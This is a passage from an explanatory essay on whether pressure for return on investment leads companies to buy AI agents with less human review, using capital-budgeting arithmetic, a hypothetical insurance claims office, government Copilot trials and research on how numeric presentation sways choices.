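# Does pressure for return on investment favor AI systems that are harder to oversee?

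## How companies approve AI projects and what makes a system overseeable

Many companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) now want to see a measurable financial return before they pay for a system. Return on investment (ROI) is a project's net financial gain divided by its cost, though people also use the term loosely for any demand that a project show a payoff. Companies also need some way to catch an AI system's mistakes, which usually means paying people to check its work. These needs can conflict because an AI project can save money by cutting wages, and paying people to check its work reduces those savings.

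Whether pressure for ROI leads companies to choose systems that are harder to oversee depends on how companies approve spending and what overseeing a system involves.

### From a department's request to an approved budget

A request for money normally starts in the department that has a problem to solve. Suppose the accounts payable team, which pays a company's suppliers, wants software to process invoices. Its manager writes a business case, which sets out the project's expected costs and benefits. Finance staff check the figures. If the request exceeds a certain sum, the case goes to headquarters, where the chief financial officer (CFO) or a committee approves it, rejects it or sends it back.

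Private companies seldom publish their rules for approving projects, but governments do. Officials of the UK and Welsh governments must follow HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) when they plan significant spending. The business case for a typical project goes through three versions, with an approval point after each. The first explains why the change is needed and narrows the options, the second identifies a preferred option, and the third sets out the deal with the supplier. When a committee makes the approval decision, the senior finance officer or another executive board member normally chairs it.

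*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* draws on a 2010 survey of 115 CFOs at Western European firms with several lines of business. The survey was done long before companies were buying AI agents, and only about one in nine of the firms contacted replied. At 97% of the firms, headquarters kept authority over major investments, and the median threshold for central approval was €500,000. Headquarters saw a median of 20 proposals a year and on average approved 78% of them. Yet 39% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters, largely because divisions had their own budgets.

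An AI project may avoid review by the committee more easily than a new factory would. Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence* (2026) describes bills that rise with each email the AI drafts, and pay-as-you-go costs spread across teams and vendors. A department can start with a small subscription and never write a business case.

Headquarters has reason to be wary of the business cases that reach it. About half of the CFOs in the 2010 survey said that divisions' forecasts came out higher than actual results, and only about a third considered the forecasts relatively reliable. To keep divisions honest, 69% put high importance on information that headquarters can verify. Headquarters can easily check that a salary has come off the payroll, but better judgment in the accounts department is hard to verify, so a finance chief can ask for proof of it without being hostile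 to the project.

### How finance measures a return

Suppose the invoice software costs €100,000 today and saves €60,000 in each of the next two years. Its ROI is 20%, a net gain of €20,000 on a cost of €100,000. Its payback period, the time until the savings cover the cost, is 20 months if the savings arrive evenly.

Payback is quick to calculate, and managers with little training in finance can follow it. But as CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Capital Budgeting* points out, it ignores the time value of money: a euro next year is worth less than a euro now. It also leaves out whatever happens after the payback date. One reason CFOs still use it, according to Graham's *Presidential Address* (2022), a study of how companies practice corporate finance, is that they consider the information in their plans reliable only about two years ahead. This encourages them to look at near-term cash.

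Net present value, or NPV, deals with time directly. As Macmillan's *Evaluating Investment Choices* sets it out, the analyst nets costs against benefits in each period, discounts each result to today's value and adds them up:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, …, T

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in period t, T is the last period, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the company requires. For the invoice software:

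- At r = 10%: −100,000 + 60,000/1.10 + 60,000/1.10² = +€4,132
- At r = 15%: −100,000 + 60,000/1.15 + 60,000/1.15² = −€2,457

A positive NPV means that the project earns more than the required return. The same software can therefore pass at one company and fail at another solely because they use different values of r. The rate a project has to beat is called the hurdle rate. In theory it should equal the cost of capital, which is the return the company's lenders and shareholders expect. According to AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), a summary of a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 62% of organizations follow this rule. The other 38% set a higher rate. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that large companies mentioned on calls with analysts and found that they averaged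 three percentage points above the cost of capital. If the company's cost of capital is 10% and it adds those three points, the invoice software still passes, but its NPV is only about €86, so almost any extra cost would make it fail.

### Hard and soft benefits

All of these measures need numbers, and some benefits of an AI project are easier to quantify than others. A hard benefit, such as a salary no longer paid, shows up in a budget. Public bodies call it cashable or cash-releasing. A soft benefit, such as time saved, better decisions or fewer errors, is real but doesn't lower any budget line by itself.

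The College of Policing's *Appendix* (2026), a guide to types of benefit from the professional body for police in England and Wales, classifies efficiency savings that reduce labor costs as cash-releasing. Time savings are not cash-releasing, although an analyst can still put a monetary value on them. Reduced risk and improved compliance with the law, the main benefits of human review of an AI system, are among those that an analyst can describe only in words. On this classification, a company can put a figure on what it pays for review but not on the main benefits it gets.

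The same software can bring either a soft or a hard benefit. If a tool halves the work of four clerks, the benefit is soft while all four stay and becomes hard when the manager cuts two of the jobs.

### One invoice, handled three ways

When an invoice arrives by email, someone has to match it to an order and a delivery record, enter it in the ledger and pay it.

An assistive tool drafts, suggests or analyzes, while a person decides and acts. For example, it might read an invoice, fill in the payment form and flag a price that does not match the order. A clerk then checks and corrects the form and makes the payment.

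An autonomous agent carries out a multi-step task and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. For example, an agent handling an invoice with the wrong price finds the order, writes to the supplier, updates the ledger and prepares the payment. The company can keep a human in the loop, so that the payment waits until a clerk approves it, or on the loop, so that the agent pays by itself while a clerk watches and can intervene.

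FSN's *Agentic AI in Finance* (2026) advises companies to let AI agents prepare, reconcile and recommend, but to keep people in control of approvals, ledger postings and submissions to outsiders. The paper, from a publisher for finance executives, also promotes the software vendor Prophix.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale. It takes one imaginary agent and keeps its model, tools and task the same while changing the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver who steps in only at obstacles and consequential actions, or an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Since the agent never changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Buyers may find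 it hard to tell autonomy from capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent completes tasks but not how much human involvement it requires.

### Four questions about oversight

A system is overseeable to the extent that people can see what it does, understand it in time, stop it and undo its actions. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

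To see what the system did, people need a record. According to FSN, a full record should show who started the task, what data the agent used, what ran, which controls it triggered, what changed and who signed off.

Oversight depends partly on whether people can understand what a system did in time to act. A complete log with thousands of lines helps little if the payment run starts at five o'clock and the clerk needs until the next morning to work out why the agent matched an invoice to the wrong order. FSN expects well-designed agents to explain their reasoning and cite their inputs, but the clerk still needs time to compare the explanation with the record.

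How well people can oversee an AI agent depends partly on how they can stop it. An emergency stop halts all of the agent's work, good and bad, and may leave a batch of invoices half posted. A control that lets a clerk hold a single payment is more useful, and the clerk will probably use it more readily.

Oversight depends partly on whether people can undo what a system does. An accountant can reverse a ledger entry, but money sent to a fraudster's account may never be recovered. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI systems, classifies automated credit decisions as human on the loop only if people can override them afterwards. Otherwise, it classifies the system as "human-out-of-the-loop", even if people are monitoring it.

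### Autonomy is not the opposite of overseeability

An agent that does more on its own is often harder to oversee, but not always. Feng and colleagues warn that without a user's intervention, simple errors can compound over many steps, and that attackers gain more openings as autonomy rises. But they also describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator, which has high autonomy but can do very little wrong. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), on the design of agents for regulated work, likewise treats the freedom to act alone and the range of available tools as independent dimensions.

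The reverse case is common in offices. A clerk pastes an invoice into a chatbot on a personal account, asks whether it looks right and copies the answer into the ledger. Deloitte calls the unauthorized use of AI by employees "shadow AI". The software has almost no autonomy here, since a person does everything. Compare it with an agent that logs every step, can pay only known suppliers up to €2,000 and holds each payment for 24 hours:

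| | Logged agent with limits | Clerk with an unrecorded chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| See | The log shows each match and payment | The company has no record of the question or the answer |
| Understand in time | A reviewer has a day to trace a payment to its order | A reviewer depends on the clerk's memory |
| Stop | A reviewer can hold one payment or all of them | The clerk can ignore the answer, but nobody else knows to step in |
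| Undo | The company can cancel during the hold, seldom after it | The company can correct the ledger but cannot recall the pasted text |

An auditor would find the agent easier to check than the clerk. But the clerk looks at every invoice before money moves, and a good clerk will notice things that no spending limit covers. Without the log, the limit and the hold, the agent would be harder to oversee than the clerk. Those features cost money to build, and someone has to read the log.

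### Two choices and a chain of claims

A company therefore decides both which kind of system to buy and how much human review to pay for. Suppose the team handles 10,000 invoices a month. If a person spends three minutes on each one, review takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time clerks. Checking one invoice in twenty takes 25 hours, even though the agent is the same. An assistive tool doesn't guarantee careful review either, because a manager can set clerks such a high daily quota that they accept every suggestion unread.

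Financial pressure could affect either choice, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. The suspicion that this pressure weakens oversight depends on five claims, each of which could be false. The third and fourth describe separate ways of reaching the same result, so only one of them has to be true for the conclusion to hold.

1. Finance decides. The CFO, or a committee that applies the CFO's tests, determines which AI projects get money. This fails where departments buy from their own budgets. It also fails where the board simply orders the investment, as 23% of the finance leaders in Deloitte's *Finance Trends* survey of 2026 say mostly happens with large AI and technology projects.

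2. Finance gives soft benefits less weight than hard ones. This fails where the people in charge accept reasons without a price on them. HM Treasury, in *The Green Book* (2026), requires that of British officials: they may rank options by summary figures, but the ranking alone is not enough for a decision.

3. That weighting favors agents that remove jobs over tools that assist people. This fails if companies buy agents and keep the staff, which is what FSN expects. The agent's benefit is then as soft as the tool's. It fails too if an assistive tool lets a company leave vacancies unfilled, which is a hard benefit with a person still in charge.

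4. The same pressure trims the human review around whatever system the company buys. This fails where a law or an auditor fixes the amount of review, or where the business case includes the cost of the errors that reviewers would catch.

5. The result is weaker oversight, meaning that people become less able to see, understand, stop or undo what the system does. This fails if the lost review was nominal, with reviewers who lacked the time, information or authority to change anything, or if logs and spending limits do the job better than the reviewers did.

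## How a business case can rank the least supervised option first

A finance department can discount soft benefits and still pick the best project if the discount is about right and the figures leave out nothing large. An example with made-up numbers can show how the ranking goes wrong when either condition fails, but not how often that happens.

### Three options for a claims office

An insurer's claims office employs 100 people at $80,000 each, a payroll of $8m a year. Its manager can ask headquarters for one of these:

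- An assistive tool reads each claim and drafts a decision, which a person then makes. It saves 15% of the staff's time, worth $1.2m at their salaries, and costs $0.3m a year.
- An autonomous agent settles claims, and ten reviewers check its decisions. The agent removes 40 jobs, which saves $3.2m. It costs $0.9m a year to run, and the reviewers cost another $0.8m.
- The same agent settles claims with no reviewers.

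The agent will sometimes pay a fraudulent claim or reject a valid one. Its expected loss is the sum of each possible error's probability multiplied by its cost. Suppose this loss is $0.2m a year with the reviewers and $1.5m without them, and that the company bears all of it. Suppose also that staff who use the tool make no more mistakes than they do now. The example ignores severance pay and the cost of installing the software.

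Finance staff count the removed salaries in full but only a fifth of the time the tool saves, because they doubt that the rest will lower spending. They leave out losses from errors because nobody has given them a figure. The first column of results below follows their method, and the other columns add what it leaves out.

| Net result per year | As finance counts | With all saved time | With error losses | With both |
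|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive tool | −$0.06m | $0.9m | −$0.06m | $0.9m |
| Agent with ten reviewers | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| Agent without reviewers | $2.3m | $2.3m | $0.8m | $0.8m |

Finance's figures rank the agent without reviewers first and show the tool losing money, so a committee would have rejected the tool. When everything is counted, the agent with reviewers ranks first, the tool second, and the agent without reviewers last. The company should therefore pay for review. The complete business case for this office still favors automation, because the reviewed agent beats the tool.

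The middle columns show that the two omissions have different effects. If the company counts all the saved time, the tool passes, but the unreviewed agent still ranks first. Counting the error losses instead moves the reviewed agent into first place, though the tool still fails. A company that valued soft benefits properly but changed nothing else would therefore still drop its reviewers.

Even when a business case includes expected losses, ranking the options by ROI can put the unreviewed agent first. If an analyst subtracts the losses from the benefits, the unreviewed agent earns $0.8m on spending of $0.9m, an ROI of 89%, while the reviewed agent earns $1.3m on $1.7m, or 76%. The company would be $0.5m better off with the reviewers, but their pay lowers the ROI by adding to spending. If the analyst adds the losses to the costs instead, the reviewed agent has the higher ROI, at 68% compared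 with 33%.

### When review pays for itself

Review pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

L₀ − L₁ > C

Here L₀ is the expected loss without review, L₁ is the expected loss with it, and C is the cost of the reviewers. In the claims office, review reduces the expected loss by $1.3m a year, from $1.5m to $0.2m, and costs $0.8m, so its net benefit is $0.5m a year.

The rule includes neither the $3.2m in salaries nor the agent's running cost, because both are the same with or without reviewers. The case for dropping review is therefore no stronger for an agent that saves a lot in wages than for one that barely covers its cost.

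Sometimes cutting review is right. Suppose the office handles only small claims, and the unreviewed agent's expected loss is $0.6m rather than $1.5m. The reviewers then prevent $0.4m of losses at a cost of $0.8m. The agent is worth $1.7m a year without them and $1.3m with them. If the loss with review stays at $0.2m, review is worth its cost only when the expected loss without it exceeds $1m.

Cutting the reviewers can also save money when the agent is as risky as before but the reviewers are not very effective. If they prevent only half of the original $1.5m in losses, they save the company $0.75m, slightly less than their pay. A manager could then reasonably dismiss them, or ask whether they would catch more with fewer claims to check or better access to the files.

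The company could also hire only some of the reviewers. Suppose five reviewers, assigned to the riskiest claims, cut the expected loss from $1.5m to $0.5m. They cost $0.4m, so the agent is worth $1.4m a year with them. Five more reviewers would cost another $0.4m and prevent only $0.3m in losses. The full team of ten passes the break-even test when compared with no reviewers, but the company does best with five, so it should apply the test to each addition to the team.

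### Why saved time seldom becomes cash

Finance has good reasons to count only a fifth of the saved time. Fifteen percent of 100 people's time adds up to 15 full-time jobs, but each person gains only 72 minutes in an eight-hour day and still has more than six and a half hours of work to do. The manager would have to rearrange the work before doing without 15 of them.

HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) gives British officials a similar example. Ten staff process 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system lets them process 150. According to the framework, managers can choose to release cash by cutting the budget and keeping output the same, or keep the budget and accept more output.

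The same choice applies to an agent. If the claims office bought the unreviewed agent and kept all 40 people for other work, finance would count a fifth of $3.2m, or $0.64m, against a running cost of $0.9m, a loss of $0.26m. If the office bought the tool and left 15 vacancies unfilled, finance would count the whole $1.2m, and the tool would show a gain of $0.9m. Finance's method therefore favors whichever software reduces the payroll. That is easier with an agent that takes over whole jobs than with a tool that saves everyone an hour a day, but the method gives no credit for autonomy itself.

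The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, concludes in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that experience in government and business has not yet borne out promises of large financial savings. According to the guide, saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time, and speeding up one step doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process, especially when the work has to wait for approvals or human judgment. If a claim sits for two days until a supervisor signs it, a faster draft won't get the claimant paid much sooner. Someone looking for a bigger return could then decide to remove the supervisor's sign-off.

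Official trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, show that even the time staff save is hard to measure. The largest trial gave 20,000 British government employees licences for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. People picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts used the midpoints, with 60 minutes as the maximum. The survey had no option for people who had lost time by using Copilot. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, a review of studies of AI in the public sector, criticizes research that omits this option and notes that people report their own use of time very badly.

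The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a stronger design. It compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusted for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But the department did not assign licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial. Users said they often spent the saved time on work they considered more valuable, such as project delivery or strategic planning, which may benefit the department but does not reduce its payroll.

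*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a smaller trial in which staff kept diaries of the tasks they used Copilot for. The evaluators tried to subtract the work that Copilot created by counting time as lost when someone didn't use the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a 1.5-hour saving on generating images into a half-hour loss. The evaluators found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, but they had collected little data on this because it was not one of their main aims. Some staff used the time for more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch.

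These savings are much smaller than the 15% assumed for the claims office. Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the hypothetical tool saved 4% of the staff's time, the saving would be worth about $0.3m, roughly what the tool costs. A specialized claims tool could well save more than a general office assistant, but the trials give a finance chief reason to question the 15%.

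A small time saving can look large when it is multiplied across many meetings. The Ministry of Justice has a tool that transcribes and summarizes probation officers' meetings. The ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) multiplies 1.2 million meetings by an assumed saving of ten minutes each to get 200,000 hours, and labels the result illustrative only. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports a National Audit Office case study that puts the tool's potential saving at 450,000 hours a year. Either figure could impress a committee, but neither measures what the officers did with the time.

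In the House of Commons letter *AI efficiencies* (2026), Public Accounts Committee chair Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown called the 26-minute figure "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it. He also asked how saved time would turn into benefits for the public sector, and whether those would outweigh the costs of licences, training, maintenance and new security staff.

Private companies have the same difficulty. *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business* (Gibson, 2026) reports advice to finance chiefs that Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published in November 2026. Gartner analyst Grace Gstalder calls AI-generated capacity "a resource, not a return," and the firm finds that productivity gains in most organizations are too small to materially affect financial results or consistently lower headcount.

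Gartner recommends that CFOs decide where the freed time should go, hold teams accountable for how they use it, and trace it to outcomes such as revenue, avoided costs or lower risk. One suggestion is to bring work back from outside contractors. Suppose the claims office pays outside adjusters $0.6m a year, and its own staff take over that work in the time the tool frees. Finance can then count the full $0.6m as savings, and the tool earns $0.3m while the office keeps all its staff.

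Gartner also tells CFOs to stop treating AI as a direct way to cut headcount. In its survey of 1,303 senior leaders of business functions, conducted between January and April 2026, 23% said AI had reduced headcount and 17% said it had increased it. These are shares of leaders, so they don't show whether total employment rose or fell, but they suggest that a business case shouldn't take an agent's job cuts for granted either. If the claims office removed only 20 of the 40 jobs, the unreviewed agent would save $1.6m in salaries and show a gain of $0.7m on finance's figures. With ten reviewers, it would lose $0.1m. So if job cuts fall short, the cost of review, which the project could otherwise have covered, can push it into a loss.

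More output isn't necessarily worth money. In *More output isn’t better business*, Zane Rowe, the CFO of the business software company Workday, tells Estrada (2026) that AI might let a finance team produce twice as many reports without improving the business. He prefers to ask whether the team anticipates problems and improves decisions. Workday sells AI agents, so Rowe has a commercial interest in a broad view of their benefits. But his objection also applies to a claims office that uses its spare hour to write longer letters.

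The right discount therefore has to be measured, and it affects the ranking. If the office puts half of the saved time to good use, the tool is worth $0.6m − $0.3m = $0.3m a year, which is less than even the unreviewed agent's $0.8m after error losses. The tool covers its cost once the office uses a quarter of the time well, but the office must use about 92% of it well for the tool to beat the unreviewed agent. How managers use the saved time therefore matters a great deal to the case for buying the tool, but not to the case for keeping the reviewers.

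### How large, rare losses go missing

The reviewers are valuable because they prevent losses, and the College of Policing lists avoided costs as non-cash-releasing. A manager can point to the $0.8m saved on payroll by cutting the reviewers, but not to a lawsuit avoided by keeping them.

Past records are a poor guide to expected losses when the worst losses are rare. Suppose the $1.5m expected loss has two parts. Everyday errors cost $0.5m a year. Each year the agent also has a 2% chance of misreading a policy term across thousands of claims and costing the company $50m, which adds $1m to the yearly expected loss. An office that runs the agent without reviewers for five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing this failure. In that case, its records will show losses of $0.5m a year. Based on those records, even perfect reviewers could prevent no more than $0.5m a year in losses, and they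 cost $0.8m, so an analyst who applies the break-even rule correctly will recommend doing without them. A three-month pilot is even less likely to include the rare failure. To account for it, someone has to estimate it from engineering tests, other companies' experience or judgment, and a finance department may trust such an estimate less than a payroll figure.

In other cases the loss does show up, but in another department's budget. Wrongly rejected claims can lead to lawsuits, which the legal department pays for, and to complaints, which customer service handles. If those departments would have borne $0.6m of the $1.3m in losses that review prevents, review saves the claims manager's budget $0.7m and costs it $0.8m. Cutting the reviewers improves that budget by $0.1m but leaves the company $0.5m worse off.

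Under the British government's efficiency framework, HM Treasury lets a department report a saving only after deducting the costs of achieving it. The saving must not cause unplanned costs elsewhere in the department, in other departments or in local government, and it must not harm performance. Cutting the claims reviewers would fail those conditions if anyone traced the lawsuits to the cut. A private company can adopt the same rule, or charge the legal bills to the claims office.

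Better bookkeeping doesn't help when outsiders bear the loss. Some people whose valid claims the agent rejects will never appeal, and the insurer keeps their money. Suppose claimants bear half of the $1.3m this way. Review then saves the company $0.65m and costs it $0.8m. Dropping the reviewers is profitable for the company, even though it costs the company and its claimants together $0.5m a year. The finance department has counted the company's own costs correctly, so the calculation changes only if a court or regulator makes the company pay for claimants' losses, or if its managers care about those losses anyway.

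Public bodies also separate effects on their own budgets from effects on everyone else. In the Treasury framework's example, an agency finishes road improvements early. The wider economy benefits, but the department's spending doesn't change, so the gain isn't counted in its efficiency figures. Officials are still supposed to evaluate and report such effects separately.

A business case that ignores outsiders can also undervalue automation. The insurer may leave out the benefit to a claimant of being paid in an hour instead of three weeks. If reviewers slow those payments down, their $0.8m cost doesn't include the harm to claimants from waiting.

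## Evidence that investment appraisal favors what can be counted

In the claims-office example, finance staff marked down the value of the time the assistive tool saved and left out the losses from errors. Psychologists have tested whether people favor benefits expressed as numbers, and accounting and IT scholars have asked companies how they appraise investments.

### The same facts as numbers or as words

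In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance for each. In most of the experiments, people chose between two options, each of which was better on one attribute. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared as words, icons or a bar graph. By their count, people shifted toward the option that was better on the numeric attribute in 20 of the experiments, and the other tested a possible explanation. They call this tendency quantification fixation.

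In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. The first engineer was more likely to advance through the ranks (95% versus 80%), and the second was more likely to stay with the company (90% versus 70%). Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" in place of the numbers. The researchers told them which percentage each phrase stood for, so both formats gave the same information.

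| Likelihood of advancement | Likelihood of staying | Share who chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Words | Words | 32.7% |

Choices did not differ significantly between people who saw both advancement and retention as numbers and people who saw both in words. Compared with those two groups, the share choosing the engineer more likely to advance was 12 to 16 percentage points higher when only advancement was given as a number, and 6 to 11 points lower when only retention was. Most people in all four groups still chose the engineer more likely to stay, so the format swayed a minority and would matter most in a close decision.

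A business case for an AI agent often mixes formats too. The salaries the agent saves appear as a figure, while the risks that human reviewers reduce are described in words. The experiment suggests that some readers will give the salaries more weight than they would if both were in the same format.

The effect also appeared when people had money at stake. In another experiment, 1,000 people each hired one of two workers and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw the workers' scores on a math game and on a game about judging angles, one shown as a number and the other as a bar. They hired the better math player 66.5% of the time when the math score was shown as a number, and 54.5% of the time when the angles score was shown that way. Math scores were the better guide to trivia performance, so people who saw the angles score as a number earned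 6% less. A preference for numbers therefore does harm when the number is the poorer guide, though it can help otherwise.

Evidence is scarcer outside surveys and laboratories. Chang and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram for people to vote on which of two charities would receive $1,000. They hoped for 1,000 voters and got 236. The charity with the better score for accountability and finance won 48.3% of the votes when that score was shown as a number and 35.6% when it was shown as a bar. The difference was about as large as the effects in the other experiments, but with so few voters it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

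An investment committee may consider one proposal at a time. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describe an experiment in which each person saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. For an expensive hotel with a high rating, 72.4% chose to book when the rating was shown as a number, compared with 40.2% when the price was shown as a number. For a cheap hotel with a middling rating, the format made no real difference. People can therefore favor numbers even when they aren't comparing options, though they don't always.

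### Why a number carries more weight

Chang and colleagues think numbers have more influence mainly because they are easier to compare. People can subtract 80 from 95 directly, but working out the gap between "almost certain" and "a very good chance" takes an extra step.

To test this, the researchers asked participants to choose between two plans for a park, one with a higher score for community benefit and the other with a higher score for efficiency. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the plan with the higher benefit if benefit was the attribute given in numbers, compared with 75.0% if efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the attribute given in numbers no longer had an advantage and was even at a slight disadvantage.

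In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, quantification fixation was about ten percentage points larger for each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort with numbers. Actual skill with numbers, measured with a short test, made no significant difference. Finance staff are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they may be more prone to quantification fixation, but the researchers did not test them as a group.

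Other results bear on how a company might try to correct the problem. The effect persisted when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45, so presenting salary savings as an honest range probably wouldn't remove their advantage. It also persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing. People didn't seem to take a number as a sign that an attribute was important. In a choice between restaurants, about three-quarters considered cost more important than travel time, regardless of which was given as a number.

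### From survey participants to investment committees

Most of the participants were online workers who earned 32 to 40 cents for a two- to three-minute survey. They decided alone, usually about an imaginary case. A committee has analysts, more time and members who can object, and it may know from experience which departments exaggerate.

The experiments also differ from real appraisals because Chang and colleagues made sure that "almost certain" and "95%" meant the same thing. In a real business case, a benefit often appears in words because nobody has measured it, so a committee that gives it less weight may be reacting to real uncertainty. The experiments show that format alone can change a choice, but they don't show how far a finance department gives less weight to benefits described in words because of format, and how far because of justified doubt.

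Kadous, Koonce and Towry (2005), in *Quantification and Persuasion in Managerial Judgement*, studied a situation closer to a company's decision. According to *It's All in the Numbers. Or Is It?* (2003), a business-school article about their research, MBA students with work experience read about a company considering whether to postpone costly maintenance. In some versions, the manager who had prepared the proposal was about to move to another post and could raise short-term profits by postponing the work.

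The researchers found that a good quantitative analysis made the preparer seem more competent and a favorable outcome more plausible, but under some conditions it also led readers to criticize the details, which could cancel the gain. If the preparer's interests conflicted with the company's, numbers were unlikely to make the proposal more persuasive unless readers believed the numbers came from objective data. Towry, one of the researchers, warns that a proposal full of subjective guesses can do worse than one with no numbers.

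Cutting human review is like postponing maintenance, in that the company saves money now and may suffer a loss later. A committee that knows a manager gains from the cut may well examine the figures critically. But because salaries are easier to verify than prevented losses, it could find more fault with the estimate that supports review than with the saving that supports cutting it. Kadous and colleagues did not test that comparison, but their results suggest that putting a number on the benefits of oversight may not be enough to persuade a committee.

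### The dispute over factory automation

Accounting scholars made a similar complaint about factories in the 1980s. Manufacturers were then considering computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), in which computers link and control the stages of production. One of these scholars, Robert Kaplan, wrote in *The Accounting Review* that capital budgeting needed a wider set of measures and that senior managers relied too much on simple short-term financial ones. In 1986 he argued that companies should keep discounting future cash flows but stop valuing hard-to-measure benefits at zero.

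The National Academies' *Management Accounting in the Future Manufacturing Environment*, an appendix to a 1986 report, lists several faults in how companies justified new equipment:

- They emphasized savings in labor, materials and energy, which are easy to quantify.
- They sometimes counted those savings for only one or two years.
- They assumed that they would keep the same volume of business if they bought nothing, even though competitors were buying the new equipment.

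Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) saved labor, improved quality, reduced inventory, shortened lead times and made it easier to switch to new products. In highly automated plants, direct labor was 5% of total costs or less. A business case based only on labor savings therefore left out much of the system's benefit.

The critics worried that companies were buying too little automation. Noble (1989), in *Techniques for Cost Justifying CIM*, wrote that many had stayed away from computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) because it was so hard to cost-justify. If that is right, a preference for countable benefits doesn't always favor machines over people, because the benefits of automation can also be hard for finance to count, as many of CIM's were.

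The same preference can still favor machines that replace labor over other kinds of automation. Zelski (2001), in *Capital investment in the new manufacturing environment*, summarizes a 1987 article by Howell and Soucy that sorts investments into three levels. The first brings only direct benefits, such as lower labor costs. The second adds indirect benefits, such as less administration, and the third adds intangible benefits, such as flexibility. A company that counts only direct benefits will count the full value of a first-level machine but only part of the value of a third-level system. Likewise, it would count the full value of an AI agent that replaces claims staff but only part of the value of one that mainly improves decisions.

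For years, the claim that poor appraisal led companies to underinvest rested on anecdotes and evidence from a few companies, as Drury and Tayles (1997) pointed out in *The misapplication of capital investment appraisal techniques*. They surveyed British firms and concluded that many misapplied discounted cash flow. This supports the claim that such mistakes were common, but it doesn't establish that they led companies to reject good projects, since a survey of methods can't show what a company would have invested in if it had used the methods properly.

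Critics often say that companies set their discount rates too high, which reduces the value of later benefits most. A benefit of $100 that arrives in a year is worth $91 today at a 10% rate and $83 at 20%, or 8% less. If it arrives in five years, it is worth $62 at 10% and $40 at 20%, or 35% less. A high rate therefore favors an agent that cuts the payroll next year over a system that gradually improves quality. It has less effect on how much human review a company chooses to pay for, because reviewers often prevent losses in the same year they are paid. The exception is harm that surfaces late, such as a lawsuit that begins years after an agent wrongly rejects a claim.

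Some defended the appraisal method and blamed the way companies used it. In *Investment Management Summary*, Martin set out the argument that capital budgeting works if companies use it correctly, which includes weighing factors that nobody can quantify. Howell and Soucy likewise wanted to keep discounted cash flow and correct the inputs. They argued that a company should compare an investment with what would happen without it, rather than assume that current conditions would continue.

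That correction applies to human review. Suppose an agent's record shows few serious errors while reviewers are checking its work. A manager who takes that record as the baseline may conclude that the reviewers are unnecessary, when the right comparison is with the errors that would get through without them.

Martin also notes the criticism that managers often use discounted cash flow to justify decisions they have already made. If an executive has already decided to buy an agent, the way the business case presents its benefits will have little effect on that choice. It could still affect the review budget, which the executive may not have thought about.

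Slagmulder, Bruggeman and van Wassenhove (1995), in *An empirical study of capital budgeting practices for strategic investments in CIM*, used questionnaires to study how manufacturers evaluated and controlled major investments in computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), a form of automation. They also looked for links between how a firm made these decisions and how well respondents thought the investments had performed financially, but called their findings on those links tentative. Even a clear link would not prove that a different appraisal would have changed what the firm bought, because well-run firms may both appraise projects carefully and operate them well.

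### What companies do when they appraise IT

The research on factories is more relevant to software if companies judge both by the same rules. Lefley (2013), in *The appraisal of ICT and non‐ICT capital projects*, surveyed large British organizations and found no significant difference between the financial and risk models they used for information technology and those they used for other projects. He did find differences in other parts of the appraisal, and he did not study how organizations assessed strategic issues.

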